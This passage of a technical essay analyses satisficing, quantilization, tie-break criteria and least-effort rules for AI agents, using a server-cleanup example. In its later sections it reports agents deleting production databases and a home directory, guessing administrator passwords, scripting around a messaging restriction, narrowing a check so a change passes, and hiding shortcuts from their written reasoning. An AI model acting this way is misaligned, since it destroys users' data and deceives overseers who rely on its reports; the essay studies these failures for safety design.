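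Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from much smaller tests. Instead of recording whether each test query causes a failure, they estimate the probability p that it would. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. On this scale, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score is often close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one query in a million should exceed, even if the test contained only a thousand. With one answer per query, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is then

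1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

which is the earlier formula with a different probability for each query. It can be high even when every p is small.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. They assumed that deployment queries resemble the test queries, and they covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test.

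Newer results are less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, to estimate how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Forecasts can fail this way when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, such as a server with nothing left that is safe to delete, because a line drawn through the common cases can't predict what happens in the rare ones.

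Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and use the forecast's error as the training loss. This cut the squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60 in a password-guarding game and about 14 in a simulated maze with traps. A model could become more predictable by becoming riskier, so they let the training lower a risk score but not raise it.

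Estimating each p takes many samples when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails more often. They then weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a reviewer should test variants of each query.

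### Rules for a deployment

The designer should fix the random seed before anyone sees the options, and the agent should have no way to change it, because choosing a seed after seeing the results is another way to redraw. People still need to be able to veto a bad plan. After a veto, the agent should by default stop and report, because a veto can make other options more likely if it triggers a new draw, but not if it ends the task.

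A log of redraws should record every discarded plan, who or what rejected it, and why. It has to include redraws caused by schedulers, timeouts and users who restart a session, as well as those from any retry loop with a verifier. The total number of draws is then the n in the n/q bound. If q is 0.8 and someone picked the result from ten draws, the bound on expected harm is 12.5 times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, or 114 on the server.

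**The whole deployment needs one risk budget that covers every copy of the agent**, since a thousand copies making one decision each accumulate as much risk as one copy making a thousand. For a total risk R over N decisions, each decision may carry a risk of about R/N. A 1% budget for wiping the disk over 100 decisions allows 0.01% per decision. People wipe the disk fifty times as often as that, so an agent that draws its actions from ordinary human behaviour can't meet the budget, whatever the threshold. The designer has to remove the option, make it reversible or require a person's approval for it.

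If harm can come from combinations of steps, the designer also needs to limit the total pressure across decisions. Each decision adds log₂(1/q) bits, plus log₂ n bits if someone chose among n draws. A limit of ten times ordinary behaviour is 3.3 bits, which the agent on the server reaches after ten decisions without any redraws. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, using the highest failure probability seen so far as a warning signal. An operator can then pause the agent before it reaches the limit.

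## Breaking ties with a second criterion

The impatient user who reruns the agent until it proposes a short plan is applying a second criterion without stating it. Designers often add one openly. Among the options that are good enough, the agent should take the fastest, the cheapest or the one that looks safest. If v is this secondary criterion, the rule is

x* = the option in S with the highest v(x)

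Once an option has passed the threshold, its value u has no further influence on the choice. The agent then maximizes v over the acceptable set S, so it takes whichever acceptable option is most extreme on v. A first-found agent would make the same choice if its proposer listed the options from the highest v to the lowest.

### The pressure a tie-break adds

The threshold alone adds log₂(1/P(S)) bits of pressure, which is 0.32 bits on the server. A tie-break that always selects option x adds another log₂(P(S)/b(x)) bits, for a total of log₂(1/b(x)).

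| Second criterion | Option taken | Bits from the threshold | Bits from the tie-break | Total bits | True harm |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most common practice | A | 0.32 | 1.19 | 1.51 | 0 |
| Fewest commands | C | 0.32 | 4.74 | 5.06 | 100 |
| Fewest files deleted | D | 0.32 | 5.74 | 6.06 | 60 |
| Most space freed | F | 0.32 | 7.32 | 7.64 | 1,000 |

In the last three rows, more than 90% of the pressure comes from the tie-break, so a reviewer who looked only at the threshold would wrongly conclude that the agent stays close to what people do. The second and third rows represent least effort and least impact, which sound cautious.

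Bits still measure how unusual a choice is, not how harmful it is, as the first row shows. A high number of bits is a reason to examine the agent's choice, since people have had little experience with that option.

### Errors in the second criterion

Choosing the option that scores best on v also selects for errors in v, so the optimizer's curse applies to this criterion too, even though it was meant to make the choice safer.

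Suppose a second model rates each plan on the server for safety, from 0 to 10. It gives A 8, B 7, C 2, D 9, E 8 and F 0. The ratings are sensible except D's. That plan moves a colleague's archive to an unreliable disk, and it looks safe because it deletes nothing. Because of this one wrong rating, an agent that takes the highest-rated plan always picks D and does 60 units of harm.

Occasional mistakes can be as bad. If the model mistakenly gives a 10 to a plan to wipe the disk one time in twenty, the agent wipes the disk in 5% of runs, ten times as often as people do. If the list contains ten variants of that plan and the model rates each independently, at least one gets a 10 in 40% of runs.

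Other people may also try to influence how options score on v. *Satisficing and Salience* (Tyson, 2008) studies buyers who can't tell which of several good enough products is best and so take the one that stands out most. This helps them if conspicuous products tend to be better and hurts them if those products tend to be worse. In a numerical example with two competing firms, neither firm advertises if buyers perceive every difference. If buyers overlook small differences, 22% of them can't tell which product is better for them, and both firms advertise, though prices change by less than 1%. For an agent, the equivalent of advertising is anything that improves a plan's score on v without improving the plan.

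### What the two-stage rule rules out

Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson (2013), in *Two-stage threshold representations*, study a chooser who maximizes one criterion among the options that reach a threshold on another. They show that if the threshold can differ from one list of options to the next, and the chooser picks exactly one option from each list, the model can produce any pattern of choices.

The proof uses any second criterion v that ranks all the options without ties, and −v as the first criterion. For each list, the threshold is the first-criterion value of the option the chooser actually picked. Only that option and those ranked below it on v pass, so maximizing v selects it. On the server, "free at most 110 GB, then as much as possible" selects A. With a limit of 150 GB, the same rule selects D, and with 400 GB it selects C.

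A reviewer therefore learns nothing from the statement that an agent "satisfices and then breaks ties" unless the designer has fixed both criteria and the threshold in advance. Once these are fixed, the agent maximizes a single ranking that puts the options that meet the threshold first, ordered by the second criterion, v.

### When a tie-break does little

A tie-break can add little when few options pass. At a threshold of 400 GB, only C and F remain, and choosing C adds just 0.22 bits. The total is still large, because the threshold has already added 4.84 bits.

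Breaking ties with v is also mostly harmless if v measures the right thing accurately. If the agent on the server could see the harm column and minimize it, it would choose A or E. Choosing between them at random, in proportion to their probability under ordinary behaviour, exerts exactly 1 bit and does no harm. The agent still goes to the extreme of v, but the designer wants it to in this case.

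A criterion is more useful to a designer if it has an upper limit that ordinary options already reach. Let v be 1 if the server keeps running and 0 if it doesn't. The five acceptable options other than F all score 1, so the agent gains nothing by searching for a more extreme one. If it draws among these five in proportion to ordinary behaviour, the pressure rises by only 0.01 bits and expected harm falls from 11.4 to 5.2. Speed has no such limit, so an agent that prefers faster plans always has a reason to look for a stranger one.

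### Lexicographic orderings and slack

Reinforcement learning has formal versions of the two-stage rule. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines a lexicographic ordering, in which the user ranks the objectives by importance and a less important one counts only if two options are equal on all the more important ones. If freeing space is the top objective on the server, the agent always wipes the disk. No two options free the same amount of space, so the second objective never matters.

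A thresholded lexicographic ordering creates ties on purpose. The user sets a threshold for every objective except the last, and the agent treats any value above the threshold as equal to it. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the clipped value of action a in state s as

Q̂_i(s, a) = min(τ_i, Q_i(s, a))

where Q_i is the best total the agent can expect on objective i and τ_i is its threshold. With a threshold of 100 GB, the six acceptable options on the server all get a clipped value of 100 and G gets 80. The last objective, which has no threshold, then decides among the six, and the agent maximizes it without limit.

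Clipping is more dangerous than a pass-or-fail threshold when no option reaches the threshold. If someone sets the threshold at 1,000 GB, no option passes, and a plain satisficing agent can stop and report that. But options below the threshold still have different clipped values, so a thresholded lexicographic agent chooses the one that comes closest, which is wiping the disk. A designer who uses this ordering needs a separate rule for thresholds that the agent can't reach.

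**Slack** sets the standard relative to the best achievable value. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller accepts arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, rather than setting a fixed limit of 30 minutes. A slack is convenient if nobody knows beforehand what is achievable, but it makes the standard depend on the most extreme option. With a slack of 20% on the server, only wiping the disk frees the required 720 GB. Clearing old build files would pass only with a slack of at least 790 GB.

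These orderings are harder to learn than to state. In one of Tercan and Prabhu's mazes, the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the usual learning method discounts later rewards. If the reward is 1 and the discount is 10% per step, the last step is worth 1 and the one before it is worth 0.9. With a threshold of 1, only the last step meets it, so the agent ignores the bad tiles everywhere else. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal within reach is worth 1, even a step away from it, so the agent may never reach the goal.

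Their alternative adjusts the agent's policy directly. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, while avoiding changes that would lower more important ones. On a maze of this type, only four of ten training runs produced an agent that succeeded at least 90% of the time.

In a simpler test of the method, the agent had to bring one function up to −0.5 and then maximize another. The point that is best for the second function scores −3.75 on the first, so the exact solution lies where the first function equals −0.5. In general, if u and v conflict, an agent that maximizes v gives up all the surplus on u. That is risky if u is only an estimate, because when an option's estimate only just reaches the threshold, its true value is often below it.

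### A threshold on the second criterion

The simplest way to use v without maximizing it is to give it a threshold too. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit (2019)* does this for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with several kinds of reward. The agent aims to choose actions whose average reward reaches the threshold for every kind of reward, and it loses nothing by choosing one such action over another.

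In the example above, a minimum safety rating of 7 leaves A, B, D and E. If the agent picks among them at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in ordinary behaviour, expected harm is 1.5, compared with 60 for an agent that takes the highest-rated option. Both agents use the same ratings, including the mistaken one for D. But the first agent uses them only to remove the two worst options, so the mistake leaves D at its ordinary frequency.

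Four options still pass this filter, so the agent needs a rule to choose among them. Choosing uniformly at random would raise expected harm to 15.3. Raising the minimum rating to 9 would leave only D, which would make the filter a maximizer again. Adding more criteria with thresholds doesn't solve the problem, because each one only shrinks the acceptable set and the agent still needs a rule for the final choice.

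### Weighting the draw

An agent can also let v influence the choice without determining it. Starting from ordinary behaviour, it gives each acceptable option the probability

p(x) = b(x) exp(βv(x)) / Z

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for reward training, with v in place of u. The weight β now multiplies the value instead of dividing it, so a larger β means more pressure to choose options with high v. At β = 0 the agent ignores v, and as β grows it approaches a maximizer of v.

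An obvious objection is that this is still optimization, only weaker. That is true, and the safety ratings show how much the strength matters:

| β | Chance of D | Chance of C or F | Pressure (bits) | Expected harm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.9% | 4.4% | 0.32 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.42 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 6.4% | 0.01% | 0.54 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 17% | Almost 0% | 0.98 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 82% | Almost 0% | 4.43 | 49.0 |
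| No limit | 100% | 0% | 6.06 | 60 |

A small weight is enough to make the agent avoid C and F, which the model rated correctly. A larger weight gains little more from the correct ratings and mainly increases the influence of the incorrect one. The best weight here is near 0.5, but a designer can find it only by measuring true harm on a sample of choices.

Pressure can rise faster than the weight β. If v is normally distributed among the acceptable options with standard deviation σ, weighting adds β²σ²/2 nats of pressure, or about 0.72β²σ² bits, so doubling β quadruples the added pressure. If v is heavy-tailed, there may be no safe weight, because the exponential weighting factor can grow faster than extreme options become rare.

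One way to limit the second criterion's influence is to set β = η/R, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible v. The odds between any two options then change by at most a factor of e^η, which is about 7.4 when η = 2. R should come from the limits of the scale, not from the options on the list. Otherwise, anyone could weaken the criterion by adding one option with a very low score.

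### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and several colleagues have designed agents that aim for a target range instead of maximizing a quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) calls this range an aspiration. The user chooses one or more quantities, such as apples bought and money spent, and specifies which expected totals are acceptable. The design does not assume that more of a quantity is better.

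Before acting, the agent works out the lowest and highest total it could expect from each state and after each action. With a single quantity, it then does the following at every step:

1. It fits the current target range into the range that each action makes possible, by shifting it up or down and shrinking it if necessary.
2. It picks one candidate action freely, and others that would move the total up or down to compensate.
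3. It draws one candidate at random. The probabilities have to keep the average of the candidates' target ranges inside the current one, and the free candidate gets as much probability as this allows.
4. It acts, observes the new state, and converts the action's target range into one for that state.

Suppose the agent on a server should free 100 to 130 GB over two rounds. The command it picks for the first round frees either 20 or 60 GB, with equal probability, and in the second round the agent can free anything from 0 to 100 GB. The expected total can therefore be anywhere from 40 to 140 GB. The middle of the target, 115 GB, is three quarters of the way up that range, so the agent aims for three quarters of what is possible in the second round, or 75 GB. It keeps the target 30 GB wide, so its target for the second round is 60 to 90 GB.

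That range is the same whether the first command freed 20 GB or 60, so the expected total is 80 to 110 GB after a poor first round and 120 to 150 GB after a good one. The average is 100 to 130 GB, as the user asked. Dima and colleagues prove that the method always meets a feasible target on average, provided the agent's model of the world is correct. But the method doesn't make up for bad luck, so a user who needs 100 GB every time may not get it.

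An agent can also meet a target for the average while sometimes taking extreme actions. In the original seven-option example, an agent that wipes the disk 6.1% of the time and otherwise deletes only its own duplicates frees 130 GB on average. This meets a target of 100 to 130 GB but does 61 units of harm. A preference for low variance in the total would count against this plan. Users can also set targets for probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of freeing 100 GB and at most a 0.1% chance of losing the backups, though they would have to foresee the risk to the backups.

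The agent applies secondary criteria when it chooses the free candidate. Many policies usually meet the target, so the agent can use the remaining freedom to be careful. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, including how far the agent departs from a default policy learned from people, and its "disordering potential". Disordering potential is the greatest unpredictability, measured as entropy, that the agent could cause from a given state, whether by malfunction or on purpose.

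They advise against minimizing any of these. The agent instead gives action a a probability proportional to

exp(−β Σ α_j g_j(a))

where g_j(a) is its score on criterion j and α_j is that criterion's importance. The server shows why this advice makes sense. If the only later choices are which files to delete, a wiped disk leaves nothing to disorder, so an agent that minimized disordering potential would favour wiping it.

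Dima and colleagues add that a random choice among adequate actions can itself be a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This requires harmful actions to be rare on the list. Their formula has no base distribution, so the choice also depends on how the list splits actions into versions. The agent can fix this dependence by adding a criterion that scores departure from the default policy as −log π₀(a), where π₀(a) is the default probability of action a. If βα_j is 1 for this criterion, the formula multiplies each action's weight by π₀(a), and the agent draws in proportion to ordinary behaviour, adjusted for the other criteria.

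### Why quantilization is not a special case

A satisficing agent starts out fitting this design, with a target range that runs from the threshold to the highest achievable total. After the first step, however, the range may no longer include the maximum.

Suppose an action reveals, with equal probability, that a directory holds either 50 or 150 GB of deletable files. The highest expected total is 100 GB, and the user wants at least 60, so the target range is 60 to 100 GB. Its midpoint is 80 GB, or 80% of the maximum, which corresponds to 40 GB in the small directory and 120 GB in the large one. The range keeps its width in the large directory and becomes 100 to 140 GB, but it shrinks to 30 to 50 GB in the small one because only 50 GB can be deleted. An agent that finds the large directory therefore no longer aims to delete all 150 GB, although a satisficing agent could.

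Dima and colleagues use "quantilization" to mean a kind of satisficing that gives some probability to every achievable expected total above a threshold, including the maximum. Their algorithm excludes the maximum in cases like this one, so quantilization isn't a special case of it. They can reproduce quantilization by converting the ends of the range separately. In the example, 60 and 100 would become 90 and 150 in the large directory, and the maximum would be included again. This method works only with a single quantity.

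The step-by-step design scales better than drawing whole policies from the top fraction q of a base distribution. Its preparation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, while the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. But drawing from the top fraction makes a harmful action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and the step-by-step design has no such cap unless the designer builds one into the choice of candidates.

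### Soft maximization of human power

Heitzig's more recent work gives a secondary criterion a much larger role. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent that aims to preserve and increase people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The agent has no threshold to reach first. They keep β finite to avoid the risks of over-optimization.

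In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive much of this objective from axioms. A person who can reliably reach any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, and the total gives the most weight to the people with the least power. The agent assigns each action a number c that falls as expected long-term power rises, and chooses the action with probability proportional to c^(−β). Because this is a power law, multiplying every c by the same number doesn't change the probabilities, whereas the exponential formula depends on the units of v.

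How often the agent picks the lowest-cost action depends on the number of actions it considers as well as on β. With β = 10, an action with half the cost of the others is 1,024 times as likely as any one of them. The agent chooses it 51% of the time when there are a thousand others, and 99% of the time when there are ten. If the low cost is a mistake in the measure of power, an agent with only ten other actions is almost as exposed to that mistake as a maximizer would be.

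## Choosing the option that takes least effort

A least-effort rule limits the agent's work, but not the disturbance it causes. Effort is still probably the easiest second criterion for a designer to trust, because an agent that does little seems unlikely to do much damage. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong notes that people who picture a satisficer as doing the minimum also expect it not to disturb the outside world more than it has to.

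If the agent on the server measures effort by counting commands, it deletes the shared backups, as before, and does 100 units of harm. The acceptable options with the next fewest commands are wiping the disk, which takes two, and moving the colleague's archive, which takes eight. All three harmful options take fewer commands than any of the three options that do little or no harm.

Finding the very easiest plan also takes effort, because the agent has to keep looking for easier ones. The commenter who wanted a satisficer to consider options from least to most effort therefore settled for a rough order.

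### Four meanings of effort

Effort can mean the time an agent spends thinking, the number of actions it takes, the energy or money it uses, or the length of the plan's description. Besides the number of commands, the table gives invented figures for the other measures. The machine times, which stand in for energy, are based on a server that deletes 50 files a second and copies or overwrites 200 MB a second. The agent thinks least about option A because it has cleared build files many times before.

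| Option | Thinking (seconds) | Commands | Machine time (seconds) | Description (characters) | True harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Clear old build files | 2 | 30 | 3 | 60 | 0 |
| B. Delete old logs | 5 | 12 | 2 | 45 | 1 |
| C. Delete the shared backups | 4 | 1 | 100 | 22 | 100 |
| D. Move a colleague's archive | 20 | 8 | 750 | 70 | 60 |
| E. Ask owners | 10 | 50 | 4 | 300 | 0 |
| F. Wipe the disk | 6 | 2 | 4,500 | 18 | 1,000 |

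An agent that minimizes thinking time chooses A, one that minimizes machine time chooses B, one that minimizes commands chooses C, and one that minimizes description length chooses F. The number of commands and the description length differ because one line of code can describe thirty repetitive commands.

Thinking time is hard to measure in a language model. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found only weak evidence that the most obvious measure, the length of the model's written reasoning, reflects how much the model searches.

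An agent that limits its thinking may also skip checks. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) cites measurements of agents that could verify only a few of their stored notes. They mostly checked notes that supported their existing plan, and they checked notes that stated a constraint on the decision far less often. The agent on the server most needs to check any old note it has about which directories are safe to delete.

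### Why harmful shortcuts are often short

Wiping a disk requires no knowledge of what is on it. Clearing old build files means picking out 150 of the 80,000 files, and if nothing in their names or locations sets them apart, that takes

log₂(number of ways to choose 150 files from 80,000) ≈ 1,570 bits

of information. If all 150 files are in one folder, a few characters are enough. Careful plans are therefore cheaper on a tidy system, while destructive plans are cheap on any system.

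In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 did roughly what option C does on the server. It was working on a routine task at PocketOS when it deleted the company's live database and all the backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A single call to the cloud provider's interface could erase a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports. The damage took little effort, but these accounts don't establish that the agent was trying to save effort.

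*Why do models task game* describes a shortcut that clearly saved work. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a check that would block any change to a code library while any file in the library contained type errors (places where the code mixes up kinds of data). It then had to submit a change that passed the check. The library already contained 258 such errors. In 69 of 100 runs the model didn't fix them, and typically wrote a check that covered only the files in its own change.

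### Work left to people and helpers

An agent that counts only its own effort has a reason to leave work to others. Moving the archive takes the agent eight commands, but the colleague could lose weeks if the unreliable disk fails. In software development, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) finds that agents increase the amount of code written more than the amount released, partly because the code has to wait for review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper and human checking gets more expensive, companies will face pressure to skip the checking.

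A designer can include other people's work in the measure of effort. Suppose that repairing one unit of harm takes as much work as w commands, so that an option's total effort is its commands plus w times its harm. Option C takes the least total effort only while w is below 1/9. Between 1/9 and 18, the agent deletes old logs, and above 18 it clears old build files, so the estimate of w can be quite rough. But the agent can't see the harm column, so someone still has to estimate how much repair each option would require.

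Delegating to another machine raises a similar problem. Starting a second agent and telling it to free 100 GB takes one command, as few as deleting the backups. If the second agent is a maximizer, it wipes the disk. Counting its two commands as well brings the total to three, which is still far below the twelve needed to delete old logs. (An agent may find rewriting itself cheap for the same reason.)

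The measure should still include the work of helpers, because otherwise delegation seems to take almost no effort. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that search for software vulnerabilities, auxiliary models used 7% of all tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The share can be much larger. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents ran out of room for their instructions, lost track of them and deleted the user's home directory.

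### What an effort cost is good for

Penalizing effort rules out many strange plans. In Armstrong's paperclip example, pressing the button takes almost no work, while turning the universe into cream cheese takes a great deal unless a helper does it. If the agent must also stop at a fixed limit on effort, and helpers' work counts toward that limit, the designer knows the most effort the agent can use.

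Today's coding agents often do too much. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found unintended changes to code in up to 59% of coding tasks, and unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tested eight models on 200 pairs of tasks and found that unnecessary defensive work was widespread and had little to do with how capable a model was. A small penalty for each action would discourage these behaviors.

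An agent that counts effort against an option also has a reason to stop when it is stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on obstacles they had no legitimate way past. Some guessed administrator passwords or tried to read protected credentials, but only after they had seen enough evidence to conclude that they were stuck. Giving the agents a tool for handing the task to a person reduced the share of runs with such unsafe requests from 3.89% to 0.68%, over 4,271 pairs of runs. Of the 29 unsafe runs with the tool, 24 came from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

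Although the agents in that experiment weren't minimizing effort, the result suggests that an agent with a budget should have an easy, legitimate way to give up when it reaches its limit. Without one, a tight budget may cause harm, since *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists scarce resources among the conditions that make efficient but unauthorized options attractive. On the server, a limit of 20 commands would rule out clearing build files and asking the owners but leave all three harmful options available.

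Some violations take a lot of effort. Another developer in the practitioner study described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts to get around a restriction on sending messages. A penalty on effort might have stopped that agent, but it wouldn't protect a restriction that can be bypassed with one command.

### Making harmful shortcuts expensive

The rule avoids harm when some harmless acceptable option takes less effort than every harmful one. On the server, a designer who counts commands has to change several prices to get there:

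| Change to the server | Cheapest acceptable option | Commands | True harm |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | C | 1 | 100 |
| Block deletion of the backups | F | 2 | 1,000 |
| Also block wiping the disk | D | 8 | 60 |
| Also block moving other people's files | B | 12 | 1 |
| Also add a one-command script for clearing build files | A | 1 | 0 |

Blocking only the deletion of the backups makes the result ten times worse, because the next easiest option is to wipe the disk. The last row shows how familiar routines can help. If someone has already written a script for the safe option, the agent has a reason to use it, but the script alone isn't enough, since the safe option would then only tie with deleting the backups.

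A designer can also make a harmful option take more effort without blocking it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives instructions for an agent to ask the user before deleting files or changing shared systems, and not to use destructive actions "as a shortcut". But a model may ignore written instructions. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the prompt, by intercepting commands, restricting permissions and requiring a person's approval.

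In a second experiment from *Why do models task game*, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart load faster without changing how it looked, but the automatic test of speed and appearance was switched off. The researchers took a run in which the model had submitted a chart that looked wrong, and replayed it many times from just before that decision. When they added a notice that the test was running again, the model stopped submitting such charts. A notice that the test was still off had at most a minor effect. This was one run of one model, but it shows that a model can stop taking a shortcut once the shortcut no longer works.

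Training that acts on a model's written reasoning, by contrast, can hide shortcuts without removing them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run of this kind. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while mentions of them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was not part of any production model. The figures also don't measure effort, and a shortcut to a high score can take more work than an honest solution. They are still a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work when judging whether it takes shortcuts.

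Better training may make such shortcuts less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An explicit least-effort rule could undo some of that progress, because it would select the passing plan that takes the least effort even if the model rarely proposed it.

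### When the shortest answer is the right one

Direct evidence supports choosing the least-effort option in language model reasoning. *First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) starts n answers to the same question in parallel, returns the first to finish and discards the rest. The method has no threshold or verifier, so it relies entirely on short answers being right more often than long ones.

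They tested it with n = 4 on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, and on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Four of the models were trained to reason at length, and the fifth, DeepSeek-V3, was not. The table averages their results over the three AIME problem sets:

| Model | One answer | Majority vote of four | First to finish | Last to finish |
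|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.2% | 74.4% | 82.2% | 61.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 69.5% | 78.4% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 63.7% | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 71.7% | 82.2% | 76.7% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.7% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 31.1% |

On the AIME sets, taking the first answer to finish beat a single answer with every model, but it beat a majority vote only with DeepSeek-R1. With Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, even waiting for the last answer worked better. Two of the AIME sets have only 15 problems each, so small differences mean little. On GPQA, the first answer to finish was slightly better than a majority vote for three of the four reasoning models. For DeepSeek-V3, it was worse than a single answer (50.0% against 53.3%).

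The method gives an answer sooner than a single run but uses more computation. With DeepSeek-R1, the first of four parallel answers arrived after 7,800 tokens on average, compared with 10,600 when the model generated only one. Together, the four used 31,100 tokens, nearly three times as many as a single answer but about a quarter fewer than a majority vote.

Agarwal and colleagues expect the method to fail when correct answers aren't clearly shorter than wrong ones. Let α be the share of answers that are correct, and let f₁ and f₂ be the distributions of length for correct and wrong answers. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an answer of length x is correct is

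α f₁(x) / [α f₁(x) + (1 − α) f₂(x)]

They assume normal distributions, set α to one half and look at the shortest possible answers. For QwQ-32B, correct answers average 10,700 tokens and wrong ones 21,300, which gives a probability of 97%. DeepSeek-V3's correct answers are also about half as long as its wrong ones, at 2,200 and 4,500 tokens. But its wrong answers vary so much in length that many are short too, which lowers the probability to 66%.

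These distributions combine easy and hard problems, which exaggerates the effect, because easy problems tend to get short, correct answers. *Re²* (2026) avoids this by drawing 128 answers to each problem, and still finds that the shorter ones are typically more likely to be correct. It attributes this to poor starts, which lead to long answers that rarely recover. In most wrong answers, the chance of success had already dropped significantly after the first fifth of the text.

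Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, cite a similar result. On 72% of the AIME 2025 problems where a model gave both correct and wrong answers, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) ran twelve models in parallel and used the answer from the first to signal that it was done. This scored 97.2%, compared with 91.5% for averaging all twelve, and took about a tenth of the steps.

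Other results from 2026 limit the finding:

- **Difficulty.** *ChainPrune* (2026) found that the shortest correct answer gets longer as problems get harder, so a fixed limit on length would mostly hurt performance on hard problems.
- **The model.** *HyperLogic* (2026) compared seven models on logic puzzles of similar difficulty, and found that the relationship between length and correctness varied from model to model.
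- **Very short reasoning.** In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a small model that checks claims against documents did best with reasoning of medium length. When its reasoning was very short, it tended to accept claims that merely resembled the text.

Cutting an answer short is also different from choosing a short answer that the model finished. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) stopped a model at the first step where it seemed confident, and accuracy fell from 55% to 44%. When they waited until the answer and the model's confidence had been stable for several steps, accuracy stayed within one or two points of full reasoning and the model used 25% to 30% fewer tokens.

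All of these experiments measure whether an answer is correct. The agent on the server could reason briefly and correctly that deleting the backups would free 400 GB.

### Auditing an effort measure

A reviewer can audit an effort measure by reading a list of the acceptable options that take the least effort. To produce the list, the agent should propose plans without carrying them out, and a program can then discard those that fail the threshold and sort the rest by effort. In the server example, a list sorted by number of commands begins with C, F and D, so the problem is visible in the first line. The reviewer should read at least the first ten entries, because if one option is blocked, the agent will choose the next.

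The agent's usual proposals partly reflect habit, so they may not include the plans that take the least effort. The reviewer should also use a separate model to find the shortest way to pass, including ways that delete data, break a rule, start a helper or leave work to someone else.

Sorting the same plans by a second measure helps to find effort that the first one leaves out. For example, wiping the disk has the shortest description of any acceptable option but takes the most machine time. A plan is worth checking more closely if it ranks this differently on two measures, or if its measured effort falls sharply when the measure excludes helpers or other people's time.

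Armstrong suggests a more demanding test, which is to give the agent hypothetical destructive powers that take no effort to use and see whether it uses them. In a simulation of the server, the reviewer could make wiping the disk effortless. An agent that only minimizes effort will always fail this test, which confirms that only the effort was holding it back. For each dangerous command, the reviewer can then lower the effort required until the agent switches to it, and compare that level with the real one. If the gap is one or two commands, a small change to the tools could close it, so the reviewer should repeat the audit whenever someone adds a command or removes a confirmation step.

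## Choosing the option with least impact

A least-effort rule limits how much work the agent does, while a least-impact rule limits how much it changes. Let I(x) be the score of option x on an impact measure. The agent solves

minimize I(x) subject to E[u(x)] ≥ t

where E[u(x)] is the expected value of x. If the task can only succeed or fail, it solves

minimize I(x) subject to P(success) ≥ p

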